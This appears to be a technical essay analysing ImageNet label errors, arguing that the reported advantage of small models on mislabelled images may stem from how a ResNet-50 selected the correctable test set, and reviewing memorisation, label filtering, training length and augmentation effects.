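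An expert relabelled four classes from the weasel family for *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). "Mink" was the only one in which more than half of the original labels were correct. In the "weasel" class, 44% were correct.

Non-experts can't reliably fix such labels. Beyer and colleagues judged ReaL to be only about as good as the original labels on fine-grained classes. ReImageNet's annotators looked up species on iNaturalist, a website with expert-checked wildlife photographs. For one picture labelled "Saharan horned viper", they traced the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", a snake that looks almost identical. Doing this for thousands of images would be impractical.

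If a rater rejects the correct name of a species, a model that gives that name loses a point. Better models identify more species correctly, so this kind of mistake could understate their gains.

The expert's weasel labels provide a small test without this problem. Kisel and colleagues scored models on 159 of the pictures. The expert had confirmed the original label on 112 of them and changed it on 47:

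| Model | Label confirmed (112 images) | Label changed (47 images) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90% | 57% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% |

EVA-02 does about as well as the other two models where the original label was right, but much worse where it was wrong. Mistaken rejections by non-experts can't explain this result. However, the result covers only four classes, and the other two models worked from the corrected class names, including "domestic ferret", while EVA-02 had learned its classes from ImageNet's own labels.

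Another way to avoid the problem is to leave out the difficult animals. The 625 classes in Kisel and colleagues' partial relabelling exclude most wildlife but keep the dog breeds. In these classes, EVA-02 leads the Noisy Student network by 2.0 points on the original labels and by 1.2 on the new ones, which leave out images with no valid class. The original scores include those images, so the comparison is slightly uneven. About 60% of the lead remains, close to the 57% on the full set, so mislabelled wildlife doesn't seem to be the main reason EVA-02's lead shrinks.

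## Whether the reversal comes from model size or from how the images were chosen

ResNet-18's rise from last place to first depends entirely on the 1,428 images in the correctable set. A ResNet-50 picked those images and suggested their new labels, so the set may favour models that give similar answers. The scores Northcutt and colleagues published suggest that such a bias explains much of ResNet-18's lead, but perhaps not all of NASNet's poor result. Northcutt and colleagues don't make this argument, which rests on rough calculations.

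### Two rankings that mirror each other

On every correctable image the original label and the new one differ, so a model's first choice can match at most one of them. Let $o$ be the share of images on which it matches the original label, $n$ the share on which it matches the new one, and $x$ the share on which it matches neither. Then

$$n = 1 - o - x$$

If $x$ were the same for all models, ranking them by $n$ would exactly reverse the ranking by $o$, whatever the models had learned. Three of the 34 models meet this condition:

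| Model | Matches original label | Matches new label | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 (PyTorch) | 210 images | 1,017 | 201 |
| Xception (Keras) | 252 | 975 | 201 |
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 280 | 947 | 201 |

Each extra match with an original label means one fewer match with a corrected label. NASNet's lead under the original labels and its fall under the corrected ones therefore reflect the same fact, that NASNet repeats more of the labels the workers rejected.

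Most of ResNet-18's lead on the corrected labels also comes from repeating fewer of the original labels. This accounts for 13.1 points of its 16.1-point lead over NASNet and 7.0 points of its 8.7-point lead over PyTorch's ResNet-50.

The two rankings are not exact opposites because $x$, the share of answers that match neither label, varies between models, especially the weakest ones. AlexNet repeats fewer original labels than most models do, but 30% of its answers match neither label, so it still ranks last under the corrected labels.

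This arithmetic also explains why the negative relationship disappeared when Northcutt and colleagues counted each model's top five answers. They suggest that models overfit to label noise mainly in their first answer, because training rewards that answer. A simpler explanation is that a list of five can contain both labels, so matching one no longer rules out matching the other.

The repeated labels could still be harmful. NASNet gives a wrong label on 280 images and ResNet-18 on only 93. The difference could come from what the models learned or from how the 1,428 images were chosen.

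### The new labels are one model's first choices

The algorithm flagged the 5,440 images with the lowest margins. A ResNet-50's first choice differs from the original label on nearly a quarter of ImageNet's validation images, or more than 11,000, and all of these have negative margins. The flagged images must therefore all have negative margins, which means the flagging model's first choice differed from the original label on every one.

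An image then entered the correctable set only if most workers preferred that first choice to the original label. On this set, the flagging model would match 0% of the original labels and 100% of the corrected ones. It would rank first on the corrected labels no matter how many labelling quirks it had learned, because the set leaves out every image on which it repeated a wrong label.

None of the 34 models matches 0% of the original labels and 100% of the corrected ones, so the model used to flag the images can't have been one of them run in the same way. PyTorch's ResNet-50 matches 13.5% and 73.7% respectively, which is still enough to lift it from 20th place to 2nd.

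The model that comes closest is ResNet-18, with 6.5% and 82.4%. Its result is odd in another way too. The table compares accuracy on the correctable set with an estimate, worked out from the whole-test-set scores, of accuracy on the images whose original labels stand:

| Model | Images whose labels stand | Correctable set, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 57% | 59% |
| ResNet-18 | about 72% | 82% |
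| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | about 78% | 74% |
| NASNet-large | about 84% | 66% |

ResNet-18 does ten points better on the mislabelled images than on the rest. Small capacity can't explain that gap, because a model that had only learned fewer quirks should do about as well on both sets. Mislabelling a picture doesn't make it easier to recognise. The correctable images may be unusually clear examples of their new classes, since a model and most of the workers agreed on them, but clear pictures should help the other models too.

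The most likely explanation is that the flagging model's predictions were closer to those of ResNet-18 than to those of the ResNet-50 in the ranking. This is only a suspicion, because the paper names a ResNet-50 as the flagging model. Northcutt and colleagues released code that reproduces their flagged errors, so anyone could easily check this by comparing the flagging model's top predictions with those of all 34 models.

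### How similarity to the flagging model pays

Suppose the flagging model and two others each repeat the original label on a share $q$ of all mislabelled images. The three are then equally prone to labelling quirks. Now keep only the images on which the flagging model did *not* repeat the label. If $\rho$ is the correlation between another model's repeats and the flagging model's, that model's repeat rate on the remaining images is

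$$q\,(1-\rho)$$

Suppose $q$ is one third. A model with a correlation of 0.8 then repeats the original label on 6.7% of the selected images, and one with a correlation of 0.4 does so on 20%. These rates are close to the real ones for ResNet-18 and NASNet (6.5% and 19.6%), even though neither hypothetical model has learned more quirks than the other. I made up the correlations, so the example shows only that selection alone could produce a threefold difference.

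This favours models that make the same mistakes as the flagging model. Such models are likely to resemble it in design, training and accuracy. Older convolutional networks would benefit more than NASNet, whose layout was designed by machine. A much stronger model would be at a disadvantage even if it had learned no more quirks than the others, because it differs from a ResNet-50 on more images.

Guo's results give an idea of how many repeats the selection removed. A ResNet-50 still gave the original label on about 41% of the images where that label is wrong according to ReImageNet, three times the rate of PyTorch's ResNet-50 on the correctable set. Some of those labels are actually correct, which inflates the 41%, but probably not by a factor of three.

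Leaving out ResNet-18, the effect of size within each family looks like this:

| Smaller → larger model | Gives original label | Gives corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 → VGG-19 (PyTorch) | 13.0% → 13.0% | 70.4% → 72.3% |
| DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-201 (PyTorch) | 14.3% → 14.7% | 72.5% → 71.2% |
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-152 (PyTorch) | 13.2% → 15.3% | 72.6% → 70.5% |
| NASNet mobile → large (Keras) | 14.2% → 19.6% | 69.4% → 66.3% |

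Three of the four larger models do worse than their smaller versions, by one to three points, and the larger VGG does better. NASNet is the best evidence that size matters, because the large version repeats clearly more original labels than the mobile one and neither is a ResNet. The way the images were chosen may also contribute to this difference. The mobile version's overall accuracy is close to a ResNet-50's, so the two probably fail on more of the same images.

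### What the experts found outside the set

Northcutt and colleagues' expert review of 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images shows how incomplete the correctable set is. At least two experts examined each image without knowing whether the algorithm had flagged it. They spent about 67 seconds on each image, agreed independently on 77% and settled the rest by discussion.

The experts judged 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled. So the algorithm does find errors, but there are eight times as many unflagged images as flagged ones. Scaled up, the experts' counts imply that about 960 flagged images have a clear alternative label, compared with the 1,400 or so unflagged ones mentioned earlier. The algorithm therefore found only about 40% of the errors of this kind. (The unflagged figure rests on 32 images, so the true share could be anywhere from a third to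 a half.)

Northcutt and colleagues treat these missed errors as favouring the small models. But the missed images are the ones on which the flagging model gave the original label or only narrowly preferred another. If ResNet-18 answers much as the flagging model does, it should repeat more wrong labels on these images, and its lead should shrink. The experts didn't review the models' answers, so this prediction remains untested.

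The review also suggests why the experts rejected about a fifth of the workers' corrections. Among the flagged images with a majority answer, the experts chose "neither" for 10.6% and the workers for only 6.4%. Northcutt and colleagues think the experts may have known a better class than the two offered. Where that happened, the workers' correction counted against a model that named the right third class and in favour of one that shared the ResNet-50's mistake.

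*Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) reports a related bias, in which annotators choose a class more often when it is proposed to them. Northcutt and colleagues reduced this risk by showing the two classes in random order, but the workers still couldn't name a third.

### Images that models fail on

Choosing images by a model's failures is a common way to build harder benchmarks, and Guo measured what it does to the labels. In this study, a *screen* keeps only the images on which one or more models fail to give the original label. Here are the shares of wrong labels among the images kept, according to ReImageNet:

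| Images kept | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All validation images | 11.1% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 28% |
| Those that all 66 supervised models get wrong | 61% |

The shares follow from a simple identity. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels among all images, $f$ the share of images that the screen keeps, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that it keeps. The share of wrong labels after screening is then

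$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

The ResNet-50 screen keeps 23.5% of the images but about 59% of the wrongly labelled ones, so $\theta$, the share of kept images that are wrongly labelled, is 0.111 × 0.59 / 0.235, or 28%. A screen raises this share whenever it removes a larger fraction of the correctly labelled images than of the wrongly labelled ones.

This is close to what the flagging algorithm did. Guo ranked the images by the 66 models' average probability for the original label and kept the same number from the bottom. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% were also among the images that all 66 models had missed. A strict screen therefore works well for finding errors.

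Screening images by model answers works badly for finding out which models repeat the wrong labels. The strictest screen keeps only about a fifth of all wrongly labelled images, those for which none of the 66 models gave the original label, so all 66 score zero under the original labels by construction. The screen removes the other four fifths, which are the images that could reveal a learned quirk. The correctable set has a milder form of this problem, because its images were screened with only one model and the others could still repeat some of the original labels.

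Using a model to select test images can strongly affect that model's results on them, as ImageNet-Hard shows. The CLIP model used to select its images ranks last of Guo's 103 models on the half of the images that come from ImageNet.

The corrected scores given earlier for this half came from strict scoring, which accepts only classes that ReImageNet's annotators found in the picture. The best model gained only 1.0 point because the 26% of its errors that became correct barely outnumbered the correct answers it lost. Guo also tried lenient scoring, which adds the annotators' classes but keeps the benchmark's own labels, so no model can lose points. The same model then gains 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. Lenient scoring would hide learned quirks, since a model that repeats a wrong label still gets credit for it.

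The ranking changes little either way. Kendall's $\tau$ between the original and corrected rankings is 0.95 under lenient scoring and 0.93 under strict scoring.

Guo's strict comparison is a useful check on Northcutt and colleagues' warning that slightly more label noise could make benchmarks favour the wrong models. Guo's figures imply, by subtraction, that about 23% of the pictures in that comparison had no correct label in the benchmark. That is well above the 9% at which Northcutt and colleagues predicted ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50, yet only about 3.5% of pairs of models changed places. This doesn't refute the reversal, which concerns only the mislabelled images, and Guo didn't rank the models on those separately.

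Guo ranked 36 further models twice, once on images that most of the 66 models had missed and once on only those whose labels both ReImageNet and ReaL confirm. The two rankings agreed less on images that more models had missed. Their agreement ($\tau$) was 0.89 for images missed by at least 40 of the 66 models, 0.85 for at least 50, and 0.72 for all 66. Only 41 confirmed images had been missed by all 66, so chance probably explains some of the fall.

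### What a cleaner test would need

No one appears to have published a critique of the reversal. Kertész's *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* repeats the explanation that small models do better on mislabelled images because they can't learn the fine-grained patterns in the training set. Guo cites the paper as evidence that label errors can change rankings. Northcutt and colleagues list three possible causes that they couldn't separate: overfitting to noisy training labels, overfitting to the validation set while tuning, and greater sensitivity to the change of labels. None of these concerns how the images were chosen.

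A test that avoids the problem would use images that no classifier had chosen and labels that people had written without a classifier's suggestions. It would compare models of several sizes, with the same design and training, on the images whose original labels those people rejected. Labelling without a classifier's suggestions is hard on ImageNet, because labellers need a shortlist of classes and shortlists have usually come from models.

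| Data | Which images | Where the candidate labels came from |
|---|---|---|
| Correctable set | those a ResNet-50 flagged | the original label and the ResNet-50's first choice |
| ReaL | all, but people saw only those on which the models disagreed with each other or with the original label | six models and the original label |
| Tsipras and colleagues | ten random images per class | a shortlist that included the original label |
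| ReImageNet | all 50,000 | annotators, who could consult OpenCLIP's 20 likeliest classes |
| CIFAR-10H | all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images | people's votes, about 50 per image |

For ImageNet, ReImageNet comes closest to settling the question, because no classifier chose its images and the annotators could ignore the suggestions. The four supervised models that Volkov and colleagues tested score within about a point of one another on the rejected labels, but all four are much larger than ResNet-18. Scoring ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and NASNet on the same images would be a much better test than using the correctable set.

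The shortlist could also be less suggestive. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a checking task that mixes objects of all classes, which makes annotators less inclined to confirm the class a model proposed.

CIFAR-10H meets both conditions, since people can easily remember ten classes without a model's help. In Guo's analysis, the most common human vote differs from the original label on 0.8% of the images, or about 80, over four times as many as the 18 in Northcutt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison. Guo trained suitable models, including VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, but used them to screen images and did not compare their answers on the mislabelled ones by size. With 80 images, a difference would have to be about as large as ResNet-18's lead over NASNet to stand out clearly from chance.

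## How labelling quirks get into a model

The correctable set probably exaggerates the difference between large and small models, but all 34 models in that comparison repeat some wrong labels on pictures they never trained on. Northcutt and colleagues named three possible causes without measuring how much each contributes. The causes lead to different predictions:

| Possible cause | What should follow |
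|---|---|
| Models fit the mistakes in ImageNet's training labels | Cleaner training labels should make models repeat fewer wrong labels, and longer training on the ordinary labels should make them repeat more |
| Researchers chose designs and settings by their validation scores | The setting with the best original accuracy should sometimes do worse than another under corrected labels |
| Correcting the test labels changes the labelling rule, and some models are more sensitive to the change | Those models should lose accuracy whenever the rules for training and testing differ, even if the training labels contain no mistakes |

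Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models fit every pattern in the training data more closely, including consistent labelling mistakes. That would be a form of the first cause.

### Memorised pictures and learned patterns

A model can learn a wrong training label by memorising the mislabelled picture, or by learning a pattern that many wrong labels share. Only a shared pattern helps it predict wrong labels on new pictures.

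Networks can memorise random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an Inception v3 on ImageNet after replacing all the training labels with random ones. The network learned to reproduce 95.2% of these labels. Techniques meant to discourage memorising reduced this only to about 90%. On CIFAR-10, a smaller Inception network reproduced every random training label but scored 9.8% on the test images, no better than guessing among ten classes.

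Small networks also have enough parameters to memorise their training labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. For ImageNet's training set at the usual resolution, that is about 2.7 million parameters, and even MobileNetV2 has 3.5 million. This suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to what a model will memorise, although the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a solution in MobileNetV2. It remains unclear why networks that can memorise so much still do well on new data, a question that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) revisits.

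Labelling quirks may get into a model partly because of the order in which networks learn. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as the networks memorised the random ones. So the networks learned the regular patterns first. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), many methods for training on noisy labels now rely on this order and treat the examples that a network fits easily as correctly labelled.

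Networks don't always learn correct labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that learned arithmetic from partly wrong answers. They memorised the wrong answers faster than the right ones, and did well on new problems only much later. Larger networks memorised faster. Perhaps the arithmetic rule was harder to find than the features most cat pictures share.

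Arpit and colleagues argue that networks learn regular patterns before they memorise much. A labelling quirk is also a regular pattern, so a network should learn it early. Methods that treat easily fitted labels as correct will then keep the labels that contain the quirk.

The mislabelled tigers show how the two kinds of learning affect a model's scores. If "tiger" and "tiger cat" have about 1,300 training images each, OpenCLIP's predictions imply that roughly a fifth of the tigers in them are labelled "tiger cat". Suppose the same is true of 100 new tigers:

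| What the model does | Matches original label | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "tiger" | 80 | 100 |
| Copies the label of a memorised tiger, chosen without regard to its label | 68 | 80 |
| Has found features that identify the mislabelled tigers | 100 | 80 |

The copying model answers "tiger cat" for 20 of the tigers, but these are mostly not the 20 that ImageNet mislabelled. It matches 64 of the "tiger" labels and 4 of the "tiger cat" ones. If a share $r$ of the labels have the same mistake, with $r$ below one half, copying costs $r$ in corrected accuracy and

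$$(1-r) - \left[(1-r)^2 + r^2\right] = r(1-2r)$$

in original accuracy. Memorising therefore lowers both scores, and corrected accuracy falls further. A learned quirk raises original accuracy and lowers corrected accuracy.

Duplicate images in ImageNet provide a direct test of whether models memorise labels. Kisel and colleagues (2024) found 797 validation images that also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set under a different label. Removing them raised the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a supervised model, from 85.56% to 86.51%, and that of OpenCLIP from 84.61% to 85.27%. These figures imply that EfficientNetV2 had matched the validation label on only about 27% of the duplicates, compared with 44% for OpenCLIP. EfficientNetV2 is normally the more accurate of the two, so it probably did worse here because it had memorised the labels on the training copies, which lowered its original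 accuracy.

### Random mistakes and regular ones

Random mistakes seem to do little harm when there are enough pictures. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) trained a ViT-Base, a mid-sized network of a newer type, on all of ImageNet with half of the training labels wrong. Its accuracy rose slightly, which the paper attributes to extra training. Accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 and on subsets of ImageNet with 10 or 100 classes. Over a million pictures, random mistakes probably cancel out because they push the model in different directions, while the correct labels all push it the same way.

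Unlike random labelling errors, systematic ones don't cancel out. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) compared both in networks that outline parts of the heart in ultrasound images. The networks were robust to random errors in their training outlines, but systematic errors generally did more damage. This is a different task with artificial errors, so the study only shows that the distinction matters.

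We can therefore learn little about ImageNet from experiments with random labels, because many of its mistakes come from a search query or an ambiguous class name. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should model labelling errors as the result of the item, the annotator and the circumstances, rather than as random noise.

The same caution applies to model size. Northcutt and colleagues propose that small models resist label noise, and they cite a paper by Arpit and colleagues for a similar effect. But in one of that paper's experiments, networks needed more capacity to reach their best validation accuracy when the MNIST training data contained noise. Capacity made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Arpit and colleagues suggest that a larger network can store the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the good examples.

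### Training for longer, with and without filtered labels

An experiment by Beyer and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test using ImageNet's own labelling mistakes. They trained ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 for 90, 270 and 900 epochs (passes through the training images). Longer training gives a network more opportunity to fit wrong labels. They also varied the training labels and the loss, which is the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

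"Are we done with ImageNet?" filtered the ImageNet training labels using BiT-L, a large image classifier. It split the training images into ten parts. For each part, it trained BiT-L on the other nine and removed every image in the held-out part whose label differed from BiT-L's prediction. BiT-L had not seen the labels it was checking, so it couldn't have memorised them. About 90% of the images remained.

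The two losses treat pictures with several objects differently. A network computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$. The usual *softmax* loss turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and penalises a low probability for the original label $g$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p_g$$

A higher probability for "monitor" leaves less for "desk", even if the picture shows both. The *sigmoid* loss asks a separate yes/no question about each class:

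$$q_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log q_g - \sum_{k \neq g} \log(1-q_k)$$

The model can now give both "monitor" and "desk" a high probability, but the training label still includes only one of them, so the loss treats the other as absent.

Here are all the results. Each cell gives original accuracy, then ReaL accuracy, as the median of three runs:

| Network | Labels and loss | 90 epochs | 270 epochs | 900 epochs |
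|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary, softmax | 76.0 / 82.5 | 76.9 / 82.9 | 75.9 / 81.6 |
| | ordinary, sigmoid | 76.3 / 83.0 | 77.8 / 83.9 | 76.9 / 82.7 |
| | filtered, softmax | 76.4 / 82.8 | 77.8 / 83.7 | 77.4 / 83.3 |
| | filtered, sigmoid | 76.6 / 83.1 | 78.2 / 84.3 | 78.5 / 84.1 |
| ResNet-101 | ordinary, softmax | 77.4 / 83.7 | 77.6 / 83.6 | 76.4 / 81.9 |
| | ordinary, sigmoid | 77.8 / 84.2 | 78.2 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 82.7 |
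| | filtered, softmax | 77.9 / 84.0 | 79.2 / 84.6 | 78.6 / 84.0 |
| | filtered, sigmoid | 78.0 / 84.3 | 79.5 / 85.1 | 79.2 / 84.4 |
| ResNet-152 | ordinary, softmax | 78.0 / 84.1 | 78.3 / 83.8 | 77.1 / 82.3 |
| | ordinary, sigmoid | 78.5 / 84.6 | 78.7 / 84.3 | 77.4 / 82.7 |
| | filtered, softmax | 78.6 / 84.4 | 79.6 / 85.0 | 79.0 / 84.4 |
| | filtered, sigmoid | 78.7 / 84.6 | 79.8 / 85.2 | 79.3 / 84.5 |

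With ordinary labels and softmax, training for 270 epochs instead of 90 improved ResNet-50's scores on both the original labels and ReaL. ResNet-152 gained 0.3 points on the original labels but lost 0.3 on ReaL, which is what a learned quirk would produce. ResNet-101 changed in the same directions, by 0.2 and 0.1 points, but the differences for both models are so small that they could be chance.

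The changes at 900 epochs are larger and look more like memorising. ResNet-152 scored 0.9 points lower than at 90 epochs on the original labels and 1.8 points lower on ReaL. ResNet-101 fell by 1.0 and 1.8 points, and ResNet-50 by 0.1 and 0.9. All three fell more on ReaL than on the original labels, as the copying model did in the tiger example.

How regular the memorised mistakes were can be roughly estimated from ResNet-152's losses. Under the copying formula, the original loss is $1-2r$ times the corrected one. Here it is half, so $r$ would be a quarter. That would mean the damage came from groups of similar pictures in which about one label in four had the same mistake. This estimate is very rough because training for 900 epochs can hurt a network in other ways too.

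### A reversal on the whole test set

The long training also produced a reversal that isn't confined to mislabelled images. With ordinary labels and softmax, ResNet-152 after 900 epochs beats ResNet-50 after 90 on the original labels, by 77.1% to 76.0%. On ReaL it trails, by 82.3% to 82.5%. The change from one network to the other has two parts:

| Step | Original labels | ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, both at 90 epochs | +2.0 | +1.6 |
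| From 90 to 900 epochs with ResNet-152 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Total | +1.1 | −0.2 |

The extra layers improved both scores, and the extra training then cancelled all of the gain on ReaL but less than half of the gain on the original labels. The final ReaL difference is only about 90 images, so the two networks might be equally accurate on ReaL. If so, a 1.1-point lead on the original labels came with no improvement on ReaL.

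Two similar pairs of models show larger ranking reversals on ReaL. ResNet-152 trained for 900 epochs beats ResNet-50 trained for 270 by 0.2 points on the original labels but trails it by 0.6 on ReaL. ResNet-101 trained for 900 epochs beats ResNet-50 trained for 90 by 0.4 points on the original labels but trails it by 0.6 on ReaL.

When the ResNets train for the same number of epochs on ordinary labels with softmax, the deeper one is always more accurate under both sets of labels. The reversals come from comparing an overtrained deep network with a shallower one that stopped training earlier, so they aren't evidence that small models are better in themselves.

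### What filtering restores

Filtering the labels prevented the damage from long training. With filtered labels and softmax, none of the three networks scored lower on either the original labels or ReaL after 900 epochs than after 90. For ResNet-152 with softmax, filtering raised the 900-epoch scores from 77.1% to 79.0% on the original labels and from 82.3% to 84.4% on ReaL, but added only 0.6 and 0.3 points at 90 epochs. The sigmoid loss also helped. After 900 epochs with both changes, ResNet-50 scored 84.1% on ReaL, the same as ResNet-152 after 90 epochs with neither.

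This is good evidence that fitting mistakes in the training labels makes models worse. It is much weaker evidence that those mistakes are how models learn quirks, because filtering barely affected the gap between ReaL and original accuracy. These are the gaps with softmax, in percentage points:

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels, 90 epochs | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
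| Ordinary labels, 900 epochs | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Filtered labels, 90 epochs | 6.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Filtered labels, 900 epochs | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If filtering had removed the quirks, the gap between the networks' accuracy on the ReaL labels and on the original labels should have widened. At 900 epochs, filtering changed the gap by at most 0.2 points, and not always in the same direction. The gap also narrowed with longer training, whether or not the labels were filtered.

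The filter probably explains this. BiT-L learned from ImageNet's labels in the other nine parts, so it presumably learned their quirks. If it classifies a kayak as a canoe, a kayak labelled "canoe" passes the filter. The filter may also strengthen some quirks by making the remaining labels follow ImageNet's labelling habits more consistently. For example, if BiT-L predicts "pickelhaube" for a picture of a soldier in a spiked helmet labelled "military uniform", the filter removes the picture, although the label is valid.

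BiT-L is also a much stronger model than the ResNets and had learned from pictures outside ImageNet, so its choice of images gave the ResNets information they could not have got from ImageNet alone. It probably also removed difficult pictures with correct labels. Some of the improvement may come from these effects rather than from removing wrong labels. A filter based on human judgements would avoid both problems.

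### Choosing settings by the validation score

Researchers usually keep the design or setting with the highest validation score. If two settings are equally good at recognition but one learns more of the labelling quirks, that one tends to score higher and be kept. Later designs build on the ones that were kept, so the effect could accumulate without any single model overfitting.

Beyer and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be for a single choice. If someone uses original accuracy to pick the best of the three training lengths in each of the twelve rows, the choice is also best, or tied for best, on ReaL in eight rows. In the other four, its ReaL accuracy is 0.1 to 0.3 points below the best. For example, ResNet-152 with ordinary labels and softmax has its highest original accuracy at 270 epochs but its highest ReaL accuracy at 90. Mistakes of this size are close to chance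 variation, and nobody has measured whether they add up over years of choices.

ImageNet-V2 provides evidence against tuning to particular validation images. But its new images were labelled by the same process as the old ones, so it would not detect a preference for model designs that learn labelling quirks.

Some training settings mainly change which of several plausible labels a model predicts. One is *random resized crop*, a form of data augmentation, which means altering training pictures to add variety. Each time the program uses a picture for training, it cuts out a random region and enlarges it. In the usual setting, the region can be as small as 8% of the picture.

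Random cropping raises average accuracy but lowers it in some classes. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) found that it hurt about 12% of ImageNet's classes. Accuracy fell by 22 points for "cassette player" and 21 for "maillot". The researchers saw no pattern in the names of the affected classes.

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy losses some classes suffer under strong cropping were smaller when scored with the re-annotated ReaL labels. They trained ten ResNet-50s at each of ten cropping strengths, then compared each class's accuracy under the strongest cropping with its best accuracy at any strength. 83 classes lost more than four points on the original labels, but only 37 did on ReaL. The 50 classes with the largest losses on the original labels lost an average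 of 5 points on those labels and 1 point on ReaL, though choosing the classes this way somewhat exaggerates the difference.

The supplement to *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* gives the losses class by class:

| Class | Loss on original labels | Loss on ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Barn spider | 15 points | 0 |
| Academic gown | 13 | 1 |
| Sunglass | 12 | 0 |
| Siberian husky | 11 | 9 |
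| Tobacco shop | 8 | 11 |

"Sunglass" lost accuracy because the networks switched to the nearly identical class "sunglasses", not because they had become worse at recognising the object. Under strong cropping, the share of "sunglass" pictures they classified as "sunglasses" rose by up to 13 percentage points, while the share of "sunglasses" pictures they classified as "sunglass" fell by up to 22 points. Pictures labelled "academic gown" often also show a mortarboard, and the networks increasingly answered "mortarboard" for them.

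Cropping can change a preference like this because a small crop may show only part of the labelled object. A crop from a picture of a car might contain just a wheel, but its label is still "car", so the network learns to label pictures of wheels "car". A different crop size therefore produces a different labelling habit from the same training labels.

Augmentation does cause some real errors. For example, strong cropping made networks confuse tobacco shops with bookshops and barbershops, and Kirichenko and colleagues warn against concluding that augmentation is harmless.

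The study shows that cropping strength, an ordinary setting, can change which plausible label a model chooses, but it does not show that tuning this setting inflated ImageNet scores. Average accuracy followed a similar trend under both sets of labels as cropping became stronger, so tuning on either set would probably have led to much the same strength.

### When training and test labels follow different rules

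Northcutt and colleagues' remaining explanation doesn't require mistakes in the training labels. Suppose one set of labels always names a soldier's helmet and another always names the uniform, and both are accurate. A model that has learned the helmet rule very well will do badly on a test that uses the uniform rule, and may do worse than a model that learned the helmet rule only roughly. Correcting test labels can have the same effect.

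Multi-label scoring removes part of this problem. Under ReaL or ReImageNet, a model is correct if it predicts either the helmet or the uniform, provided the annotators accepted both. On the correctable set only one new label counts, so a change of labelling rule can lower accuracy more there.

ImageNet's training and validation sets already differed before anyone corrected them. The organisers gathered the validation images up to three years after the training images, and Kisel and colleagues (2024) found classes whose contents had changed between the two. The "canoe" class, for example, has only kayaks in the validation set but mostly canoes in the training set. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. That building also appears many times in the training set, but among a much wider range of planetariums. A model that remembers this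 one building can score well on the class without being good at recognising planetariums in general.

Such differences make corrected labels harder to interpret. Volkov and colleagues based their class definitions on the validation images and warn that these may not fit the training set. A supervised model could lose points only because its training class contained a different mix of things.

Researchers could isolate this cause by training networks of several sizes on carefully checked labels that follow one rule, then testing them on labels that follow another, equally accurate rule. If the larger networks lost more accuracy, label noise could not be the reason, but no study discussed here ran this experiment.

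One result suggests that a model can pick up quirks without fitting individual mistakes. Kisel and colleagues (2026) used DINOv3, a network that learns from unlabelled images, to find the 11 training images most similar to each test image, then predicted its label from theirs. An isolated wrong label has little influence among 11 neighbours, but a mistake that most of them share becomes the prediction. On images where re-annotation replaced the original label with a single new one, this method was right 27% of the time, compared with 36% for a smaller DINOv3 that worked from class names alone.

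## Whether size or training on ImageNet's labels is the cause

The nearest-neighbour version of DINOv3 has about seven billion parameters, none of them trained on ImageNet's labels. It still does about as badly as the supervised models on images with rejected labels, apparently because it predicts by looking up ImageNet's labels. This suggests that exposure to the labels matters more than size. The two relabellings from 2026 allow a wider check, because some of the largest models scored on them were never trained for the task on ImageNet's labels.

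### Which models gain from the new labels

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on ReImageNet. The accuracies below exclude the 1,886 images with no valid class. The last column covers the 2,763 images on which the annotators replaced the original label with a single different one. "SigLIP 2 g" is the largest SigLIP 2 model, while "SigLIP" and "SigLIP 2" each have 400 million parameters.

| Model | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Gain | Rank | Rejected label, one new label |
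|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 1 → 1 | 35.58% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 | 2 → 2 | 36.30% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 | 3 → 5 | 36.74% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 | 4 → 3 | 42.60% |
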